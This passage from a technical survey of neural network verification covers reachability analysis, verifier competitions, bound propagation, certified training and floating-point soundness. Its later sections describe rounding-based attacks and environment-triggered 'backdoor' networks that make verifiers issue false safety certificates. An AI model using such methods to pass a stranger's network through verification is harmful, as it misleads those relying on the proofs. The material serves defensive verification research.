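If the target is an obstacle, the may set contains the dangerous starts. A tool that reported only 4.0 to 5.2 would miss a dangerous start by passing a cart at 3.9, which can hit the obstacle at 5.1. A tool that reported 3.5 to 5.5 would reject some safe starts but pass no dangerous ones. The dangerous starts therefore need an over-approximation. This under-approximates the safe starts, just as too wide a range for f certified too few safe limits.

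If the target is a charging station, the useful set is the must set, the starts from which the cart is certain to reach it. Here too, any error must leave too few starts certified rather than too many. A reported set of 4.0 to 4.8 would wrongly certify a start at 4.1, from which the cart might stop at 4.9, just short of the station.

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives an example in which backward analysis avoids a false alarm that forward analysis raises. A robot drives towards an obstacle and passes above or below it depending on where it starts. A forward analysis that encloses all the paths in one convex shape also covers the gap between them, where the obstacle is, so it wrongly reports a possible collision. A backward analysis starts from the obstacle and finds that none of the states leading to it is in the starting set, which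 proves the robot safe.

One can't simply run a neural network in reverse. A common building block, the ReLU, outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 could have come from infinitely many inputs. Rober and colleagues avoid inverting the network. They first find all the states from which at least one permitted action could lead to the target, ignoring the network. They then bound the network's actions within that region and keep only the states from which an action within those bounds leads to the target. A further refinement removed up to 88% of the over-approximation error.

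For a goal, the analysis under-approximates the set of starting states that lead to it. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) notes that this under-approximation can be empty, which is correct but certifies no starting states. Dividing the region into smaller parts can help.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use outer sets to build inner ones. One of their methods samples states from an outer set, keeps those that lead into the goal, and fits a large box inside the region they span. Samples alone can't prove that every state in the box leads into the goal, so the method then computes a forward over-approximation of the states reachable from the box. It accepts the box only if this over-approximation lies entirely in the goal.

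Akinwande and colleagues also combine forward and backward analyses that meet partway. To prove that a system reaches its goal, they show that the outer forward set lies inside the inner must set. To prove that it avoids an obstacle, they show that the forward sets do not touch the obstacle or, at the meeting point, any outer may set. On a model car, the combined method proved both properties in less than half the time forward analysis took. On an easy task with an oscillating cart, it was several times slower because the backward analysis took more time than it saved.

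### Neural network controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for systems with neural network controllers. Four tools took part, choosing from 12 problems. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. A tool can prove the specification, refute it with a counterexample or return "unknown", which counts as a warning.

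CORA returned "unknown" on the spacecraft docking problem. For 40 seconds, the craft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the station. The simulated paths look stable, but the computed set grows rapidly over time. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, and nobody yet knows whether the craft can break the limit from the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also small. In the worst corner of the starting set, the craft moves at about 0.396 and the limit is about 0.403, so an enclosure only 2% too large already overlaps the forbidden speeds.

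CORA's proof for balancing a pole on a cart covers only a reduced starting set, with each of the four ranges cut to 40% of its length, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. The results table still marks the problem as verified, with an asterisk. The network picks a new action every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10-second task. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that these frequent steps make the enclosures looser.

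The navigation problem compares two controllers of the same size that steer a robot past an obstacle to a goal. One was trained in the ordinary way on single points, and the other on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA proved both safe, but it needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller and only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. Since both are safe, the difference in time reflects only how hard they are to enclose. Developers can therefore reduce false alarms by changing the controller as well as the verifier.

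Comparing the tools also exposes some false alarms:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown, 9.5 s |
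| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result listed | unknown, 7.5 s |

No tool was the tightest on every problem. CORA returned "unknown" on the double pendulum, but this was a false alarm, since two other sound tools proved the same controller safe, one by splitting the starting set into 225 pieces and the other by splitting it into 72. JuliaReach's "unknown" on the quadrotor was also a false alarm.

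### How many warnings are real

Developers rarely know what share of their tool's warnings are false alarms. König and colleagues measured this share for the task of driving a car out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the controller must swing the car back and forth to reach the top within 200 steps. They tested six decision-tree controllers and divided the starting positions into 1,024 regions for each. For 2,737 of the 6,144 regions, there was no proof that the car would always reach the top in time. They then simulated 1,024 runs from each unproved region. In 2,698 of them (98.6%), at least one run failed, so the warning was correct.

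At most 39 warnings were therefore false, and the simulations may have missed failures in some of those regions. For any one tree, false warnings could lower the share of regions proved safe by at most 1.8 percentage points. Because the count is by region, however, a region with a single failing start counts as a correct warning even if the car reaches the top from every other start in it.

The 98.6% also depends on the controllers. None of the six trees was safe, and about 45% of their regions had no proof, so there were many real failures to find. For a tree with no failing starts, every warning would be a false alarm, no matter how tight the enclosures were.

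For pole balancing, König and colleagues measured how much the over-approximation added to the true result. The excess was negligible in a single step, with a median of at most 0.02% of the true result's width. It builds up over many steps, because a box that slightly overlaps one of the tree's thresholds produces an extra piece with a different action. In 21 cases, they split the part of the starting set that led to the first warning into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of those cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step of the original warning without triggering another, which showed that the approximation had caused the warning to come too early.

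Even so, the warnings were useful for training. König and colleagues traced each one back to the states it came from and retrained the tree from there. In the valley task, this produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 when the extra training used ordinary starting states.

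## Neural network verification

Neural network verification is the task of deciding whether a network meets a specification on every input in a given region. Reachability tools face this task at every step, when they bound the actions a controller might choose anywhere in the current set. The task also arises outside control, most often for image classifiers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied specification. It requires a classifier to give the correct answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The region is usually a box around that image, with half-width ε. If ε = 2/255, each pixel value may move up to two steps in either direction on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

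A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest-scoring class. It is robust on the region if the correct class's score minus every other class's score stays above zero throughout, so a verifier has to bound each of these differences. The network computes the scores in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

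### Intervals and straight lines

A network with two neurons is enough to compare the main methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The output is 0 for negative x, equals x from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5 because the second neuron cancels any further growth of the first. The true maximum is 0.5, so the claim "f is at most 0.6" is true.

*Interval bound propagation* applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. Here the first neuron's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so f lies in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]. The upper bound of 1 doesn't prove the claim. f could reach 1 only if x were 1 for the first neuron and at most 0.5 for the second, which is the dependency problem again.

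CROWN, a method based on linear relaxation, keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by whichever line is needed, until only a linear function of the original inputs is left. To bound f from above, it needs the upper line for the first neuron, (x + 1)/2, and the lower line for the second, λ(x − 0.5), because f subtracts the second neuron. This gives

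f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. It equals 1 − λ/2 at x = 1 and 3λ/2 at x = −1. The bound is 1 with λ = 0, which is no better than the interval bound, and 1.5 with λ = 1, which is worse. The best slope is λ = 1/2, where the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for such slopes automatically, one for each neuron.

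In deep networks, interval bounds can be much looser than linear ones. To spread a network over two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to replace some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The final bounds were still sound, but far too wide to prove anything useful.

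### The convex relaxation barrier

Even the best slope leaves the claim about f unproved, and using more lines doesn't help. The tightest convex shape around a ReLU's graph is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines 0 and z. A linear program, a standard optimisation problem that can be solved quickly and exactly, can use all three sides for every neuron at once, but it still returns 0.75 for f. It finds this value at x = 0.5, where the first neuron's triangle allows an output of 0.75 and the second's allows 0. This counterexample is spurious because the first neuron's real output there is 0.5.

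In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) showed that many verifiers, including CROWN, relax each neuron separately and so can't do better than this linear program. They solved the program exactly for a range of trained image classifiers. The gap between what verifiers could prove and what attackers could achieve hardly shrank, so choosing better lines would not close it. To close it, a verifier has to relax several neurons together or split the problem into cases.

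### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases. The tool first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound is too loose, it cuts the region in two and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts it proves safe and keeps cutting the others until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Cutting the input range once, at x = 0, is enough to prove that f stays within the limit of 0.6. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0, so f = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs exactly x. Setting λ = 1 for the second neuron then gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is the true maximum. Intervals alone need at least five pieces to prove the same limit: one from −1 to 0.6 and four of width 0.1 from 0.6 to 1. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but need fewer pieces.

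As in reachability analysis, cutting the input works well only when there are few variables, and a small colour image has 3,072. Tools for larger networks therefore usually split on neurons. One branch assumes a neuron's input is at least 0, so that ReLU(z) = z, and the other assumes it is at most 0, so that ReLU(z) = 0. (In f, the cut at x = 0 does this for the first neuron.) β-CROWN builds these assumptions into the bound calculation, which lets a graphics processor handle thousands of branches at once.

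Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear on that branch and the tool can bound it exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but only with unlimited time. The PyRAT verifier's developers state this condition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). With a time limit, any such tool will leave some safe networks unproved.

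### Exact solvers and NP-completeness

Another option is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. For the first neuron of f, with output y, one adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ a and y ≤ x + 1 − a.

If a = 1, these conditions force y = x, and if a = 0, they force y = 0 and x ≤ 0. The second neuron has a similar variable, so the solver can check all four combinations. Three give maximum values of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the fourth is impossible because x can't be both below 0 and above 0.5. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe the triangle again, so the exact method and the relaxation differ only in whether a must be a whole number.

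| Method | Upper bound on f | Proves "f is at most 0.6"? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | no |
| Straight lines, best slope | 0.75 | no |
| Linear program over triangles | 0.75 | no |
| Intervals, five pieces | 0.6 | yes |
| Straight lines, one cut at x = 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Exact solver | 0.5 | yes |

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. Good solvers skip most of them, but no known method is fast for every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the paper on Reluplex, an early exact verifier, with the proof that verification is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each like "a or b or not c".

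The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron per condition, the outputs sum to 0 exactly when every condition holds. Because inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, a second sum adds ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable. This term is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The specification requires that the two sums are never both 0, so the network violates it exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was exact and fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast, along with every other problem in NP.

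Many networks are easier to verify than the hardest cases. A yearly competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all 100.

### Attacks

An adversarial attack searches for a counterexample. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at an input in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the violation. If a step leaves the region, the method moves the input back to the nearest point inside it.

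The claim that f is at most 0.4 is false, and an attack that starts at x = 0.2 refutes it by climbing until f reaches 0.5. An attack that starts at x = −0.5 stays there because f is flat at that point, and it reports a maximum of 0. Both attacks return a value that f takes, so each gives a lower bound on the true maximum. The inputs they try are an under-approximation, like the three samples of x − x² earlier.

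Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, apart from rounding errors (covered in the next section). A failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, so a tool that answers "safe" whenever its search fails is complete but unsound. SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, comes close to this. It samples inputs, searches near the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers "safe" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

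One set of 60 problems in the competition contains counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. SuperSimple, a teaching tool that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, found none of them, while the winning tool found 45. Taking SuperSimple's failed searches as evidence of safety would therefore have been wrong on at least 45 of the 60 problems.

### VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition and ran on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The last column of the table includes problems that a tool didn't attempt and a small number of wrong answers.

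| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 736 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came second, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

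SuperSimple refuted 85% as many properties as the winner but proved only 27% as many. Almost a third of the problems concern two tiny sentence classifiers, for which counterexamples are easy to find. Without these problems, the shares are 66% and 24%. Simple methods therefore find most of the known counterexamples, while most of the proofs need splitting or other refinements. But the choice of problems exaggerates this contrast. For one set of 200 problems on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the designers had removed every case that plain CROWN could prove. On the rest, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none.

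The share of solved problems also depends heavily on the kind of network. For traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only +1 or −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them, and the other nine remain unresolved. For small vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as safe. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so a tool that answered "safe" every time would probably have got the same result.

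How a network is written matters too, as it did for interval arithmetic. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by replacing neurons that never switch between 0 and positive output with neurons that do. The two leading tools still solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter set, while SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 properties that hold.

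### Certified training

If the same function can be easy or hard to verify, developers can try to train networks that are easy. The small network f has an easier version:

0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

This has the same value as f for every x. The interval bounds are now [0, 1] for the inner ReLU, [−0.5, 0.5] for the input of the outer one and [0, 0.5] for its output. The result therefore lies in [0, 0.5], which is the exact range, so the simplest method needs no cuts here.

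The 2021 textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a general result that neural networks can approximate a very wide class of functions in a form whose interval bounds are also tight. However, the number of steps needed to build such a network is likely to grow exponentially with the size of the input domain, so the result does not provide a practical method.

Certified training looks for such networks by trial and error. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on individual images. Certified training also computes bounds for the whole box around each image and adds a penalty if these bounds allow a wrong class to score highest. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network more robust or easier to bound, and usually does some of both. Interval bounds are popular despite being loose, because they are fast enough to recompute at every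 training step.

Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained on a mixture of attacked images and interval bounds. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
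|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the gap between standard and certified accuracy is 17.5 percentage points. Undecided cases account for 6.6 points, and the other 10.9 are images for which the verifier found a counterexample. The share of images on which this network is robust therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wide network, the same calculation gives 60.3% to 74.6%. Because the two ranges overlap, the wide network could be at least as robust as the first, and its certified accuracy may be lower only because it is harder to verify.

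The competition used 60 of the hardest and moderately hard cases from these networks and allowed about six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN proved 27, refuted 11, and left 22 unresolved. SuperSimple also refuted 11 but proved none.

The certified networks are much less accurate than networks trained only for accuracy, which classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The certified network in the first row classifies 83.5% correctly, and protection against changes four times as large lowers this to 57.2%. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since a network that must ignore small changes can't use fine detail. Some of it comes from the method, because the training also penalises networks that are robust but whose outputs are hard to bound.

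### The largest verified networks

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for this network, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN left 77 properties unproved on the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

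Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, since a tool must store the coefficients of its linear bounds as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a synthetic network with about a billion weights, which took 27 gigabytes of memory on one processor, or half that on each of two. The network had only one hidden layer, and they did not test whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything.

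Guarantees for much larger classifiers can come from a network's *Lipschitz constant* K. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most K·d. If the score of the correct class leads by a margin m, and K also limits how fast that margin changes, no input change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on K, but often a very loose one. For f the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. Since f(0) = 0, the bound proves only that f is at most 2, which is worse than the interval bound.

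Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the looseness by building networks almost entirely from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1. This let them train and certify classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest classifies 57.0% of test images correctly and is certified on 41.2% for changes with a total length of up to 36/255 across all pixel values. A separately trained version classifies 41.0% correctly and is certified on 22.4% for changes with a length of up to 1.

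The method doesn't carry over to existing language models, which rely on attention to let each token (a word or part of a word) draw on information from earlier ones. Hu and colleagues left attention out because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that strictly limiting the constant would also prevent attention from focusing sharply on single tokens, which many tasks require.

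Attention is also hard for bound propagation. An attention head sets the weight of an earlier token by multiplying numbers computed from the current token (the query) by numbers computed from the earlier one (the key). Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that bounding a single head exactly is NP-hard if the query and the keys can both vary within boxes, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, the exact answer is easy to compute. Ataei also developed a method that bounds the parts of the calculation jointly. On the heads of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN.

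Verifiers still handle GPT-2 only in parts, although it is smaller than VGG-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention in GPT-2's first two layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that bounds carried through many layers often become too loose to be useful. It therefore verifies each layer separately, on an input region built from the values that sampled sentences produce at that layer. Combining these results into a proof about the whole model would require each layer's output region to fit inside the next layer's input region. At the sixth layer, the input region was still about five times too small.

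Many of the properties being checked are false, so a better verifier wouldn't necessarily produce more proofs. For example, Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

Developers don't usually publish the sizes of frontier language models, but the largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The regions of interest are also far larger than a box around one image. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model, not look inside it, may need a number of runs proportional to the number of possible inputs. Tools that read the weights can cover many inputs at once, but only if those inputs form a region with a compact description,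 and nobody has such a description for "every prompt a user might type".

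## Proofs about a model and the system in use

Most of the bounds in the last section describe a network as a mathematical function on exact real numbers. But computers store most numbers in *floating point*, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation. A verifier can therefore prove something that is true of the function but false of the program people run, because its over-approximation contains every output of the function but misses some outputs of the program.

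### The order of addition

The common 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but only the even ones from there to 2^54. The sum 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2^53. The result then depends on the order of operations:

- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. A neuron may add thousands of products, and graphics processors split such sums among many units working in parallel, so the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the individual run. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways.

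Interval arithmetic can miss errors caused by the order of floating-point additions, even if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In double precision, a program that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 returns 0, although the exact answer is 1. A tool that follows the same order bounds 2^53 + 1 by [2^53, 2^53 + 2] and the result by [0, 2], which contains both answers. A tool that instead computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 needs no rounding and returns [1, 1]. This interval contains the exact sum but not the program's output, so if the specification requires a positive result, the tool misses a violation.

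Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity made this argument in *No Soundness in the Real World* (ICML 2025). They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, including outputs that vary from run to run. They proved that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, and argued that practical soundness takes far more computation. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, which misled all the well-known verifiers they tested. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes these networks as backdoors triggered by the execution environment and not by an input.

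### From rare accidents to deliberate attacks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier for image classifiers. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on it, then searched the region covered by the proof for an image that the running network misclassified. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same calculation and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Successes ranged from 8 of the 64 images on one implementation to 32 on a fast but less accurate one, although the network and the proofs were the same.

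CROWN, the linear relaxation described earlier, did better because its looser bounds left an accidental safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but for none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false certificates there. However, this margin has no guaranteed size, and Jia and Rinard also constructed a network that CROWN wrongly certified.

Murray asked whether the much larger slack in Lipschitz bounds is always enough to prevent false certificates. The certifier computes with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it, so neither a programming error nor its own rounding could explain a false certificate. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of at most about two millionths in length. A search of the certified test images found none at the sizes people certify in practice,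 from 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then altered the classifiers so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a permitted change that altered the classifier's answer. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true counts of false certificates may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

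Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for people certifying their own, normally trained 32-bit networks, but it is a serious risk when they accept a stranger's network because a verifier has passed it.

### Covering the rounding errors

One remedy is to widen the bounds. *TAO* (2025) gives the standard formula for a sum of n numbers, added one after another. The computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

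γ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^−53 in the 64-bit format and 2^−24 in the 32-bit one. The sum of the absolute values is the same in any order, so one bound covers every order. For 2^53, 1 and −2^53, the exact sum is 1 and the bound is about 4, so the computed result must lie roughly between −3 and 5. A verifier using this range would warn that the result might not be positive. The warning is correct if the program computes 0 and a false alarm if it always computes 1.

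Verifying a whole network requires such a bound to hold for every permitted input. The floating-point version of a network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can shift the outputs. The table compares the resulting certified accuracy for 32-bit networks with that of ERAN, an older verifier that can also account for rounding. ERAN's figures are for a smaller region around each image and omit part of the rounding error, both of which favour ERAN in the comparison.

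| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, rounding covered | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, rounding partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST, balanced | 71.3% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

Measuring the rounding on a more precise run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure from 17.0% to 27.5%. Neither tool certifies anything in a 16-bit format. The formula applies only when (n − 1)u is below 1, but with u = 2^−11, a sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives about 1.5. Large language models commonly run at 16 bits or fewer.

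Most leading verification tools don't account for rounding error. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and several others as assuming exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

### Changing the network or verifying its code

Another remedy is to deploy a network that computes in *fixed point*, where every number is a multiple of a fixed step. Such numbers behave like integers, so the order of addition doesn't affect their sum as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard point out that this can even remove the errors of floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of 0.5 and every weight a multiple of 0.25, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 0.125, so rounding to the nearest such multiple removes any error below 0.0625. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate the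 integer arithmetic of such networks, bit for bit, into a problem for an exact solver.

The proof then applies to the network in use, but it may be hard to find. The traffic-sign classifiers for which no tool at VNN-COMP 2026 found a proof are an extreme case, because each of their neurons has only two possible outputs.

Developers can also verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 verification problems of this kind. ESBMC made no mistakes in its basic configuration, but it solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but also raised 121 false alarms. Giving CBMC the MUSL library's code for the mathematical functions that the programs call reduced the false alarms to 25. The verifier's model of a program therefore has to include the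 libraries the program calls, which are often larger than the program itself.

The verified network can differ from the deployed one for reasons other than rounding. Developers usually export a network to another format before verifying it, which can change how it pads images or which parts of the input it ignores. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it. The proofs don't cover the fast routines for graphics processors, which TorchLean explicitly marks as something the user has to trust.

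A verifier can also contain bugs. To help catch the resulting errors, it can produce a proof that a much simpler program checks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that these proofs tend to be extremely large, so the verifier needs more memory and the checker performs worse. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to shorten them by splitting each into two parts. The first proves the property for a simplified network, and the second proves that the simplified network over-approximates the original. Neither part shows that the original network matches the deployed program, so the property may not hold for that program even when the proof passes the check.

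### Wrong verdicts at VNN-COMP 2026

In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample as real even if it broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted region.

In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly inside the region. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample counted as correct, and any tool that had answered "safe" was wrong. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not be used to mark other tools wrong. Two tools that contradict each other can therefore both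 receive points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference run also rounds and a borderline case might come out differently on another computer.

A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer cost 150. Guessing therefore pays only for a tool that is right more than 93.75% of the time. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong:

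| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate is an early, unfinished tool. The last column counts both misses and claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so it doesn't measure unsoundness alone. It can also undercount misses, because the organisers usually learn that a "safe" answer is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, which bases its "safe" answers on samples, has only two errors on record. Ladner and colleagues list proofs for every "safe" answer as a longer-term goal for the competition.

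### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a proof that covers every rounding error describes only a network's inputs and outputs. Whether a spacecraft stays below its speed limit also depends on the equations of motion, and whether a chatbot's advice harms anyone depends on what people do with it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring these effects into the proof. Their framework has three parts:

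- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects. For example, it could allow a set of possible human behaviours, and the proof would then have to hold for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide, from no world model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws.

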